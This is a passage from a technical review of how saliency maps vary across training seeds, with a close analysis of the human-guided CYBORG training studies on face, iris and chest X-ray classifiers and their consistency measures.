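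SHAP often gave different explanations for the same trained model. In one case, a model predicted with 94% probability that a loan applicant was a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP gave the main reasons as the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credits and the length of the loan. Another run on the same prediction gave the applicant's savings, checking account and credit history.

Such changes were most common on Give Me Some Credit, a table of 45,000 borrowers. With one trained transformer, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of SHAP runs, compared with 4.4% on a smaller credit dataset and 5.9% on the diabetes data. The borrower data has only ten features, few enough for SHAP to try every combination, so the variation should come from the background sample. Increasing that sample from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs whose top three features differed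 from 49% to 19%.

Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. This is plausible because a model trained on a few hundred rows depends heavily on chance, while models trained on tens of thousands are likely to be more alike. The background sample stayed at 100 rows in both cases.

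Hwang and colleagues also made SHAP much more repeatable by replacing the random sample with a set of cluster centres that summarise the data. But on the borrower data, this moved the explanations further from those that SHAP gave with the full training set, and the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

The background sample could affect Watson and colleagues' measure. If each network had its own sample, and SHAP used that sample for every image, all of that network's maps would shift in the same direction. A classifier could learn to recognise the shift even if the networks were identical. The results for integrated gradients and the support vector machine make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. CAM, Grad-CAM and plain input gradients don't sample anything, so differences between their maps across runs come from the networks.

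### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout, separately and then together, with 100 networks in each of the four conditions. They used small fully connected networks on three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of animals and vehicles). They repeated everything with four batch sizes and four saliency methods, including input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

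The CIFAR-10 networks were about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the networks within the accuracy tolerance predicted different classes. Apicella and colleagues therefore compared two networks' maps only when both predicted the same class.

The study plots the overlap between the networks' most important features and bases its conclusions on how the four conditions rank. On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had the lowest overlap. Varying everything at once gave similarly low overlap, so the initial weights seem to account for most of the variation. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout overlapped more. The pattern was much the same for all four saliency methods and every top-k size.

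On the images, the four conditions were much closer together. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual features whatever their initial weights. They also point out that the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 values, compared with a handful for a table, so two maps are more likely to share some of them by chance. This second point doesn't explain the average overlap, because the chance level for the top 10% is 10% however many features there are. More features only make the chance overlap vary less from image to image.

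Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the fully connected networks and 0.1 for the ResNets. With steps a hundred times larger, the ResNets may have moved much further from their initial weights, so it mattered less where they started. Overlap between individual pixels may also have been low in every condition, which would leave little room for the conditions to differ. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the type of data, the type of network and the learning rate all changed together. Training both types of network on the same images, at several learning rates, would help to separate them.

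In their study of human-guided training, Boyd and colleagues started all their runs from the same ImageNet weights. If most of the variation comes from differences in initial weights, those runs should already be fairly consistent under ordinary training, and human guidance would be less likely to improve consistency further. Watson and colleagues' X-ray networks also started from pretrained weights and were more consistent than the digit networks, although the data and architecture differed too. But a consistency of 0.33 is still far from 1, so sharing initial weights doesn't remove the variation.

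Summaries of a whole dataset may vary less across seeds than maps of single images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank the regions of each image by importance and take each region's median rank over the test set. They correlate these rankings between networks trained for different purposes to detect shortcuts, such as those related to a patient's sex. They report that the correlations are stable across seeds for face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Two runs could therefore rank regions similarly over a whole dataset but produce different maps for a particular image.

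### Opposite maps in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, changing the seed can reverse a saliency map. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the final layer, called the classification head, uses it to predict the image's class. One popular method for making saliency maps applies the same head to each patch token and records the score for the correct class. People usually expect the object's patches to score higher than the background's.

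Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on artificial images of a small square "object" placed at random on a noise background. They trained small transformers in 147 configurations, with three seeds for each. Some were classifiers, and others learned to match each image with a paired list of numbers, much as CLIP matches photographs with captions. In one matching configuration, one network's maps usually scored the object higher, another's usually scored the background higher, and the third's showed no clear preference. Networks trained on the same task performed similarly. The effect was weaker in the classifiers. In one configuration where the object normally scored higher, one seed partly reversed the pattern.

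Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a toy transformer can give the best possible answers with any of these three kinds of map. In a simplified version, an image has three patches, which contain 5, 1 and 1 units of evidence for the correct class. The class token receives the total, 7, multiplied by a number α, and the head divides by α, so the class score is 7 whatever α is. Each patch token keeps its own evidence and also receives α × 7, so after the head divides by α, the patch's score is its own evidence divided by α, plus 7.

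| α | Class score | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| −1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7.05 | 7.01 |

All three networks give the same answer for every image, so they have the same label loss. With α = 1 the saliency map highlights the object, with α = −1 it highlights the background, and with α = 100 it is almost flat.

These results come from tiny networks, artificial images and one saliency method, so they don't show how often real classifiers reverse their maps. But they do show that networks can have different maps and still use the same evidence. The three toy networks use the evidence in exactly the same way, and integrated gradients would give them identical maps. CAM, like the patch-scoring method, reads a hidden layer, so two runs could in principle have different CAMs and still depend on the same parts of the image.

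### Text classifiers

Saliency maps for text classifiers also change with the seed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two networks correctly classified the sentiment of a text with high confidence but gave weight to completely different words. The results were similar for attention weights, gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

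Saliency maps also vary between larger language models that start from the same pretrained weights. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish opinion articles from news. To rule out differences in quality, they selected the 100 networks with the closest accuracies (95.0% to 95.7%). For two short news texts, they then compared the networks' explanations, which list how much each word contributed to the prediction. The average correlation was only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. For a passage about a parliamentary motion, the maps from two seeds emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the map from a third emphasised political actors such as the government and the European Union.

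Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 text features, such as the number of adjectives and quotation marks. It reached the same solution and gave identical explanations every time. This supports the view that Watson and colleagues' support vector machine was consistent because its training has one best solution. But the logistic regression was only 88.9% accurate.

Madhyastha and Jain found that deep networks can become more consistent without losing much accuracy. Their method updates a running average of the network's weights after every batch and replaces the weights with that average at the end of each pass through the training data. In one experiment, this reduced the difference between the attention patterns of networks trained with different seeds by about 60%. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly on most datasets, although it fell from 87.4% to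 85.9% for one network on hospital records. The method uses no human annotations, so a gain in consistency under human-guided training doesn't by itself show that the human maps were necessary.

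## Ten runs each on fake faces, iris spoofs and chest X-rays

Boyd and colleagues (2024) trained three architectures on three tasks, with ten runs for ordinary training and ten for each version of human-guided training. They report the average and spread of accuracy over the ten runs, but present the saliency maps only as pictures.

### The CYBORG loss

For a single training image, the CYBORG loss is:

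loss = (1 − α) × D(network's CAM, human map) − α × log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so −log p is the cross-entropy loss. D is the difference between the two maps. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and a lower α gives the human map more influence. The program averages the loss over the images in a batch.

The program rescales both maps from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so D depends on the pattern of the CAM, not on the size of its values. For example, a CAM with cells of 10.1, 10, 10 and 10 becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0. If people marked only the first cell, D is zero and the network gets no penalty, even though that cell supplies only about a quarter of the class score.

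In their first version, Boyd and colleagues used squared error for D and set α to 0.5, choices they later called arbitrary. They used CAM because it needs only a forward pass, whereas Grad-CAM would require an extra gradient calculation at every training step.

For the 2024 study they compared five versions of D: the absolute difference (L1), squared error, a loss based on SSIM, and SSIM combined with each of the other two. The choice affects which mistakes cost most. Suppose that people marked only the first of four cells, and compare two CAMs that each put some extra weight elsewhere. (The SSIM column treats the four cells as one window and ignores the small constants.)

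| Rescaled CAM | Mean absolute difference | Mean squared error | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.12 |

L1 penalises both CAMs equally. Squared error and SSIM penalise one strong stray spot more than two faint ones.

Boyd and colleagues tried each version of D with values of α from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. That makes 96 distinct settings, because D has no effect when α is 1. For each combination of task and architecture, they chose the setting with the highest average accuracy on the validation images over ten runs. If they ran every setting ten times, they trained about 8,600 networks for this search.

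To find a setting that would work more widely, they also ranked the settings within each combination and added up the ranks. The overall winner, which they recommended for new tasks, was SSIM with α = 0.75. In the tables below, this is the general setting, and the one chosen separately for each combination is the tuned setting. They chose both by accuracy, not by how consistent the maps were.

### The images and the people who marked them

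The training sets were small, but two of the validation sets were much larger than the training sets they went with.

| Task | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Source of human maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or synthetic face | 1,821 | 20,000 | 700,000 | Drawings by online workers |
| Real iris or spoof | 765 | 23,312 | 12,432 | Drawings by university volunteers |
| Normal or abnormal chest X-ray | 1,988 | 1,508 | 3,802 | Radiologists' eye movements |

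The face maps come from people who weren't very good at the task. In the 2023 study, Boyd and colleagues showed workers 1,000 pairs of faces and collected 10,750 responses. On average, 62% of the responses to a pair were correct. The team used only the drawings that came with correct answers, but some of those answers must have been guesses. If every worker either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 25% would have known and 38% would have guessed correctly, so about 60% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. This model is crude, and the true share may be lower because accuracy varied widely from pair to pair. Still, many of the drawings may mark regions that didn't help anyone spot a fake.

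The face test is also harder than a split of one dataset. All the real training faces come from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a collection of frontal portraits. Half of the synthetic faces that workers saw came from SREFI, which blends parts of those portraits, and half from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates faces. The real test faces come from two other collections, one of celebrities and one from the photo site Flickr. Six generators produced the synthetic test faces, 100,000 each. The 2023 paper describes all six as withheld from training, but one of them is StyleGAN2, so the test mostly, but not entirely, measures how well the networks handle unfamiliar generators.

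In the second task, a spoof is anything presented to an iris scanner in place of a normal living eye. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) lists the kinds in a closely related dataset from the same laboratory, including printed photographs, patterned contact lenses, glass eyes and the eyes of dead people. The 2024 study used seven kinds of spoof for training and five for testing. The test set came from a 2020 competition for spoof detectors.

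The iris drawings come from an earlier study by Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2022), *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*. They recruited 150 students, staff and faculty at Notre Dame, none of them trained in examining irises. Volunteers classified each image as a real eye or one of the seven kinds of spoof, or said they were unsure, and then marked at least five regions that supported their choice. Mistaking one kind of spoof for another still counted as correct. About five people marked each image. Drawings may not be the best source for this task. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, compare hand annotations with eye tracking for detecting iris spoofs, and note that researchers have done little to establish which kind of human map works best.

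The X-ray maps come from five radiologists who examined about 3,000 scans, but all five examined only 109 of them. Most of these maps therefore probably show where one radiologist looked during one reading, whereas the face and iris maps average over several people. Boyd and colleagues also grouped twelve findings as "abnormal" to make the task a choice between two classes, so the relevant part of the image can be almost anywhere in the chest.

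### Accuracy over ten runs

Boyd and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which works like AUC-Judd but compares images instead of pixels. For the face task, AUC is the probability that a random synthetic face gets a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one, so guessing again gives 0.5. The table shows the mean over ten runs, with one standard deviation.

| Task | Network | Ordinary training | General setting | Tuned setting |
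|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DenseNet-121 | 0.528 ± 0.050 | 0.619 ± 0.032 | 0.714 ± 0.013 |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 0.526 ± 0.057 | 0.617 ± 0.046 | 0.669 ± 0.024 |
| Faces | Inception v3 | 0.555 ± 0.033 | 0.628 ± 0.047 | 0.704 ± 0.024 |
| Irises | DenseNet-121 | 0.881 ± 0.022 | 0.911 ± 0.014 | 0.929 ± 0.009 |
| Irises | ResNet50 | 0.885 ± 0.024 | 0.916 ± 0.008 | 0.921 ± 0.019 |
| Irises | Inception v3 | 0.877 ± 0.023 | 0.905 ± 0.011 | 0.917 ± 0.017 |
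| X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.734 ± 0.024 | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.762 ± 0.004 |
| X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.733 ± 0.005 | 0.750 ± 0.007 | 0.755 ± 0.004 |
| X-rays | Inception v3 | 0.737 ± 0.007 | 0.749 ± 0.009 | 0.753 ± 0.008 |

Human-guided training did better in all nine comparisons, and chance differences between random seeds are very unlikely to be the reason. Even in the weakest case, the tuned networks' lead over ordinary training is about 3.6 times its standard error. The size of the gain varies. On X-rays it is only about 0.02 to 0.03. On faces it is large, but the ordinarily trained networks were barely better than guessing. They may have scored poorly because they learned to recognise the style of the Grand Challenge portraits, and the test set contains none of those portraits.

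With tuned settings, accuracy also varied less between runs in eight of the nine comparisons. For DenseNet on faces, the standard deviation fell from 0.050 to 0.013. Some of the smaller reductions could be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. With the general setting, the standard deviation fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Even so, networks with the same accuracy can have very different maps, as Watson and colleagues found with digit classifiers.

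Boyd and colleagues tested dozens of settings for human-guided training but made no comparable search for ordinary training, which gave the tuned networks an advantage. They kept the optimiser and learning rate the same throughout and regard this as a fair comparison. But lowering α also shrinks the classification term, which has a similar effect to lowering its learning rate, so the human map isn't the only thing that changes. The general setting is a stricter test, and the networks still improved everywhere, though on faces the gain was only about half to two thirds as large. But they chose that setting on the same three tasks, so the results aren't independent evidence of how well it would work on a fourth.

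A later experiment also suggests that the face result depends heavily on the settings. As a baseline for their own methods, Piland and colleagues trained ten DenseNets on the same training and test faces, using squared error and equal weights, and got an AUC of 0.602 ± 0.029. That is close to the 0.633 ± 0.04 that Boyd and colleagues reported for similar settings in 2023, but well below the 0.714 with tuned settings. Piland and colleagues didn't include ordinary training, so their result doesn't show whether the gain from human guidance would replicate.

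The average for faces also combines very different results for the six generators, which the *Supplementary Material* to the 2023 paper lists separately. With human guidance, DenseNet's AUC rose from 0.529 to 0.704 on StyleGAN2, but from 0.403 to only 0.513 on StarGANv2, which redraws one face in the style of another. The other three architectures scored between 0.468 and 0.511 on StarGANv2 even with guidance, so all four performed at about chance level (0.5) on that generator.

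Human maps helped less when researchers used them in other ways. In their 2022 study, Boyd and colleagues blurred the parts of each training image that people hadn't marked, and reported an error of 16.37% on the competition's test, compared with 29.78% for the winning entry. But when they repeated the method for the 2024 study, the iris AUCs were only 0.883 to 0.891, barely above ordinary training. Blurring removes image information that the CYBORG loss leaves available. Boyd and colleagues also used human maps as targets for a network with a built-in attention module, and its AUC on faces rose from 0.428 to 0.498, still no better than guessing. In *MENTOR*, Crum and Czajka (2025) split training into two rounds, aiming to make better use of limited human data.

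### How much extra data would do the same job?

Boyd and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on more labelled images until their AUC matched that of the guided networks. This took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many images for irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many for X-rays. For faces, the ordinary networks still had a lower AUC with ten times as many images, when the supply of real faces ran out.

Ordinary training needed fewer than 2,000 labelled iris images to catch up with guided training. The validation set that Boyd and colleagues used to choose the guided settings had over 23,000. Someone with that many labelled irises could train on a few of them instead of collecting drawings from volunteers. Human maps would be more useful against a new kind of spoof with only a few available examples. The X-ray result is more impressive because ordinary training needed roughly 10,500 to 12,100 labelled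 scans, and collecting the radiologists' gaze data required no extra work from them.

The face comparison is less informative because all the extra images came from the same sources as the original ones. Boyd and colleagues note that more images from a familiar generator add little new information. The 2023 results support this. With seven times the data, an ordinary DenseNet slightly outperformed the guided one on StyleGAN2 (0.716 to 0.704) and a close relative of it, but did worse on the other four generators. The larger training set reduced the overall AUC of Xception, a fourth architecture in that study, from 0.691 to 0.581. A better comparison would add a similar number of faces from several new generators and cameras.

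### What the averaged maps show

Each of Boyd and colleagues' pictures shows one run's CAMs averaged over every test image. On all three tasks, the averages from ordinary training have no clear focus and vary from run to run, while those from guided training are compact and look much alike. On faces, the guided networks in the 2023 study highlight areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, much as people do.

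The contrast was stronger in some networks than in others. In 2023, Boyd and colleagues found it obvious for DenseNet and ResNet. For Inception, ordinary and guided networks highlighted similar features, but the guided ones focused more tightly on the face. For Xception, the maps looked alike, except that the guided ones were more compact. Xception was also by far the most accurate network under ordinary training. The 2024 study leaves it out, so its results for three other architectures may somewhat exaggerate how much guidance changes the maps.

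The pictures are good evidence that ordinary runs differ, because two runs with different average maps must have different maps for at least some images. But two runs with similar averages can still have very different maps for the same image.

Suppose two runs share a fixed pattern that accounts for 20% of the variation in every map, while the other 80% changes from image to image and is unrelated between the runs. Their maps of any one image would then correlate at only about 0.2. Averaging over 3,802 X-rays would almost eliminate the changing part, so the two average maps would correlate at more than 0.99. The average maps from ten such runs would look nearly identical, but a radiologist who retrained the network would see a very different map for the same patient.

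A blurry average can make a network look less focused than it is. If a network correctly found a small abnormality in each X-ray, its highlights would fall in different places and average out to a broad smear. The ordinary networks' average maps may therefore look unfocused partly because the individual maps respond to the particular image. This is less of a problem with faces, because Boyd and colleagues aligned them.

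The evidence that guided networks agree with people is weaker than the evidence that they are consistent across runs. Each comparison uses an average of the human maps for the training images and averages of the network maps for the test images. Nobody marked the 700,000 test faces, so Boyd and colleagues couldn't compare a network with a person on the same face. The comparison can show that guided networks tend to highlight the same general areas as people, but not that they highlight the same details in a particular photograph, such as a distorted ear that a person would notice.

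Agreement with humans on general areas means less for irises and X-rays than for faces. Boyd and colleagues observe that the average human map picks out specific features for faces but is much less specific for the other two tasks. A saliency map with a broad patch over the middle of an X-ray could resemble the human average without following the radiologists' gaze on any particular scan.

Boyd and colleagues judged by eye both how consistent the maps were across runs and how well they agreed with human attention. The *Supplementary Material* shows the same kind of picture for all four architectures and again compares the maps with the human average by eye. The appendix to the 2024 study adds more accuracy results and training curves, but no similarity scores for the maps. Crum and colleagues were the first to measure consistency numerically, with S_stability. Boyd and colleagues did test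 whether the human content of the maps used in training mattered for accuracy, by replacing those maps with noise, inverted maps, a central blob and automatic outlines.

The pictures also show CAMs, the same maps that the loss trained. Guided networks learned to make their CAMs resemble human maps on the training images, and the pictures show that this carried over to new images. This is meaningful because the networks could have just memorised the right CAM for each training image. But training usually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training labels early on, so the classification term had little left to improve. The map term could then keep shaping the CAM without much change in how the network classified the images.

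The CAM can change without changing the decision because the loss compares only one class's CAM with the human map, while a two-class network decides by comparing both classes' scores. In the following example, people marked only cell 1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Class score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM for the correct class | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| CAM for the other class | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 |
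| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |

The CAM for the correct class matches the human map perfectly, so the map penalty is zero. But cell 1 adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which class wins. The difference between the scores comes entirely from cell 4, which nobody marked and which is blank in the CAM for the correct class.

Piland and colleagues showed that this kind of loss can produce misleading maps in real networks. They replaced the human maps with a target that marked the edges of the image, and trained one DenseNet for each of the three tasks. On faces and X-rays, the CAM for the correct class moved towards the edges, so on faces it highlighted the hair and chin instead of the area around the eyes. The iris network's CAM moved less. When Piland and colleagues subtracted the other class's CAM, the highlights moved back to the chest and the eyes. They present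 only a few example images and no accuracy figures for these networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens or how it affects accuracy. But it does show that a CAM can follow its training target even when that target is plainly wrong, and the averaged pictures in the CYBORG studies rely on the same kind of map.

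## Consistency across ten runs in numbers

Average maps can hide differences on single images, so Crum and colleagues also compared the runs one image at a time, but only for fake-face detectors. For each of two architectures, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50, they trained ten networks with ordinary training and ten with the CYBORG loss. The test set had 4,000 real faces from Flickr and 4,000 synthetic ones, 1,000 from each of four versions of the generator StyleGAN. Ten Grad-CAM maps per face make 45 pairs, so each combination of architecture and training method has 360,000 pairs. S_stability is the average SSIM of those pairs, where 1 means the maps are identical.

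| Network | Training | Real faces | Synthetic faces | Overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 0.696 ± 0.191 | 0.760 ± 0.127 | 0.747 ± 0.144 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet | Human-guided | 0.884 ± 0.115 | 0.931 ± 0.061 | 0.922 ± 0.077 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 0.334 ± 0.152 | 0.406 ± 0.135 | 0.392 ± 0.142 | 0.54 |
| ResNet | Human-guided | 0.879 ± 0.129 | 0.941 ± 0.073 | 0.929 ± 0.091 | 0.63 |

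Human-guided training made the maps more consistent in both architectures, for both real and synthetic faces. The overall scores weight synthetic faces four times as heavily as real ones, apparently because they average over the five sources of images. With equal weights, human-guided training would raise DenseNet's score from 0.728 to 0.908 and ResNet's from 0.370 to 0.910, so the weighting makes little difference.

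In every row, the maps are less consistent on real faces than on synthetic ones. This may be because the training set included StyleGAN2 images but no faces from Flickr.

### What the spreads describe

Crum and colleagues describe the figures after the ± signs only as one standard deviation of the result. Pooling the real and synthetic figures, with the same four-to-one weighting, reproduces the overall standard deviations, so the figures must measure how much consistency varies from face to face, or from one pair of maps to another. They aren't margins of error, and they don't measure how much the average would change if someone trained ten new networks, because each average comes from a single set of ten.

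A single unusual run could change the average a lot, since each run belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs. Suppose that nine of the ordinary DenseNets had maps as alike as the guided ones, with an SSIM of 0.922, and that the tenth scored only 0.05 against each of them. The average would be 0.748, almost exactly the score in the table. The standard deviation of 0.144 rules this out if it was calculated over pairs, because such a mixture would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, but not if it was calculated over faces. Publishing the average for each of the 45 pairs would show whether a single run lowered the score.

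The ResNet score of 0.392 means that many of the runs disagreed, not just one. Even if one run had nothing in common with the other nine, and those nine were as alike as the guided ResNets, the average would still be about 0.74.

Crum and colleagues also cite the smaller standard deviations under guided training as a sign of stability. The smaller spread is partly a ceiling effect, because SSIM can't exceed 1 and scores that average 0.92 have little room to vary upwards.

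### Why the architectures start apart and end together

The two architectures probably end up with similar scores under guided training because they have the same target. Similar scores don't show that a guided DenseNet's maps look like a guided ResNet's, since Crum and colleagues compared networks only with others of the same architecture.

The difference under ordinary training is harder to explain. Crum and colleagues' other tests suggest that an ordinary DenseNet's maps change less in general. When they added noise to a face, the SSIM between the maps before and after was 0.555 for DenseNet and 0.265 for ResNet. When they shifted the image and then moved the map back, the scores were 0.825 and 0.609. The ordinary DenseNets may have learned features that are more likely to be learned again in another run, or their maps may simply be smoother and vary less.

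Runs that gave different answers for the same face may also have lowered the scores. Crum and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a map of the predicted class, and S_stability includes every pair of runs, whether or not their answers matched. If one run classifies a face as real and another classifies it as synthetic, the score compares a map of evidence for "real" with a map of evidence for "synthetic". Those maps can be nearly opposite even when both runs use the same features. The ordinary ResNets were barely better than guessing on these faces, so their answers may often have conflicted.

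Such conflicts would probably reduce consistency less in guided networks. The CYBORG loss pushes the "real" maps of real faces and the "synthetic" maps of synthetic faces towards much the same facial features, so the two kinds of map should look similar. Part of the ResNet gain could therefore come from this difference. Comparing only runs that gave the same answer, as Apicella and colleagues did, would show how large that part is.

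### Consistency and accuracy

DenseNet's AUC was 0.68 under both kinds of training, even though its maps became much more consistent with human guidance. ResNet's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with guidance. The guided ResNets had the most consistent maps but a lower AUC than the ordinary DenseNets.

On their much larger test set, Boyd and colleagues did find that guidance made DenseNet more accurate. Crum and colleagues warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because they used only part of that test set, leaving out the celebrity photographs and two of the six generators. Guidance may therefore help DenseNet on some kinds of face and not on others. But on the faces Crum and colleagues used to measure consistency, the maps became more alike without any gain in accuracy.

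No later study seems to have used S_stability itself. The closest is *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026), which also compared ten networks in 45 pairs for each image, but used correlation instead of SSIM. The networks predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, on a scale from 0 to 100, and were trained without human maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze six pretrained networks and trained only a small set of new layers on top, changing the seed and the division of the images each time.

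| Network | Consistency of Grad-CAM maps (correlation) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 9.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 7.48 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 8.62 |

ResNet152 had almost perfectly consistent maps but the largest error of the six networks, while DenseNet161 had the least consistent maps and the second-smallest error. VGG16's maps agreed closely across the ten runs, but its predictions mostly followed the technical quality of the pictures rather than their authenticity, which it was meant to predict. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the influence of people's quality ratings, VGG16's predictions barely correlated with the authenticity ratings (0.01).

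These correlations are higher than they would be if the whole network had been free to change. The frozen layers give all ten versions the same feature maps, so the versions can differ only in how they weight those maps. Still, the architectures rank in the opposite order from Crum and colleagues' results for ordinary training, where DenseNet was far more consistent than ResNet. The two studies used different versions of the architectures and different tasks, but the reversal makes it unlikely that DenseNets are always more consistent than ResNets.

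### How the maps react to altered images

Crum and colleagues also measured how each network's map changed when they altered the image. A score of 1 again means no change.

| Alteration | DenseNet, ordinary | DenseNet, guided | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.555 | 0.494 | 0.265 | 0.485 |
| Shifts | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.609 | 0.716 |
| Flips | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.491 | 0.600 |
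| Quarter turns | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.851 |
| Blurring the highlighted regions | 0.501 | 0.591 | 0.698 | 0.757 |
| Blurring everything else | 0.849 | 0.687 | 0.703 | 0.781 |

After guided training, ResNet's maps changed less in every test, while DenseNet's results were mixed. Guidance brought the two architectures to nearly the same noise score, as it did for consistency, but this time DenseNet's maps became less robust. Consistency across runs is evidently a different property from robustness to changes in the image.

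In the blurring tests, "highlighted" means highlighted by the network's own map. Crum and colleagues reason that blurring those regions should change the map a lot, while blurring the rest should change it little. By that standard, guided DenseNets did worse on both tests, and guided ResNets did better when the background was blurred but worse when the highlighted regions were. Crum and colleagues nevertheless write that guidance generally raised both scores, as they had expected. But their standard calls for a lower score when the highlighted regions are blurred, and guidance lowered DenseNet's score for the background.

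Blurring the regions highlighted by the saliency maps reduced DenseNet's AUC from 0.68 to 0.44 after ordinary training and to 0.52 after guided training. Both kinds of DenseNet therefore depended on fine detail in those regions. The guided ResNets, whose maps were the most consistent in the study, were about as accurate on the blurred faces as on the originals. They therefore did not depend on fine detail in the highlighted regions. They may have relied on coarser features there, which survive blurring, or on other parts of the image. Their AUC was only 0.63 before blurring, so they also had little accuracy to lose.

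These tests provide some evidence against the worst explanation for the high consistency scores, which is that guided networks learned one fixed map for every face. A network with a fixed map would score 1 for noise and for both kinds of blurring. The guided networks scored about 0.49 for noise and between 0.59 and 0.78 for blurring, so their maps change when the image changes.

They might still respond very little to differences between clean faces. A noisy image is unlike anything in the training set, so it could change a map that hardly varies among normal faces. Comparing maps of different faces would test this directly, but Crum and colleagues don't report that comparison. It would require no new training, because Boyd and colleagues released their trained networks and Crum and colleagues released the code for their measures.

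### What SSIM adds to the score

Guided training makes maps more compact, which can raise SSIM because the maps share more empty background. Crum and colleagues measured compactness with entropy, which is highest when a map spreads its weight evenly over all 49 grid cells. They divided it by that maximum, so a completely even map scores 1. With guided training, DenseNet's score fell from 0.894 to 0.813, equivalent to going from an even spread over 32 cells to one over 24. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, found a similar drop in DenseNet's CAMs, from about 38 cells to 27. The human maps covered the equivalent of about 20 cells.

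Compactness may therefore account for some of DenseNet's gain in consistency, but it can't account for much of ResNet's. ResNet's entropy fell only from 0.875 to 0.859, or from about 30 cells to 28, while its consistency more than doubled. The highlights in its maps from different runs must have moved closer together.

Even so, two maps with an SSIM of 0.93 may highlight different things. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet50s without human maps on separate halves of ImageNet, with 500,000 images each. They compared the networks' saliency maps by SSIM and by the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

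| Saliency method | SSIM | Overlap of the top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |

The Grad-CAM maps were more than five times as consistent as the input gradients of the same two networks by SSIM, but less than twice as consistent by overlap. Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM to its concentrated, block-like patterns. Gong, Dou and Farnia noticed the same problem with SSIM in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), where one method that produces sparse maps got a high SSIM for networks trained with different seeds, although the maps highlighted different regions.

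The overlap score is too strict for Grad-CAM, though. In an image of the usual size, each cell of a ResNet50's grid covers 1,024 pixels, so the top 500 pixels would fill less than half of one cell. The score mostly measures whether the hottest points of the two maps coincide. Comparing the top 25% of the grid, about 12 cells, would be more useful for the face detectors.

Ye and Farnia's two ResNets shared no training images, yet their Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872, much closer to the 0.929 of the guided face detectors than to the 0.392 of the ordinary ones. The two studies may have computed SSIM with different settings, which would affect the comparison. Another possible explanation is that ordinary training gives inconsistent maps mainly when data is scarce. Crum and colleagues trained their face detectors on fewer than 2,000 images and tested them on faces that came largely from unfamiliar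 sources. Repeating the comparison with larger training sets would show whether the advantage of human guidance shrinks.

Saliency maps can also become more consistent without human maps. Gong and colleagues also found that networks with different seeds had more similar maps after adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network.

### The choice of saliency method

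Crum and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which favours the guided networks because, for these architectures, it produces nearly the same maps as CAM, and the CYBORG loss trains the CAM maps directly. The guided networks' high scores therefore don't show that the decisions behind the maps became as consistent as the maps themselves.

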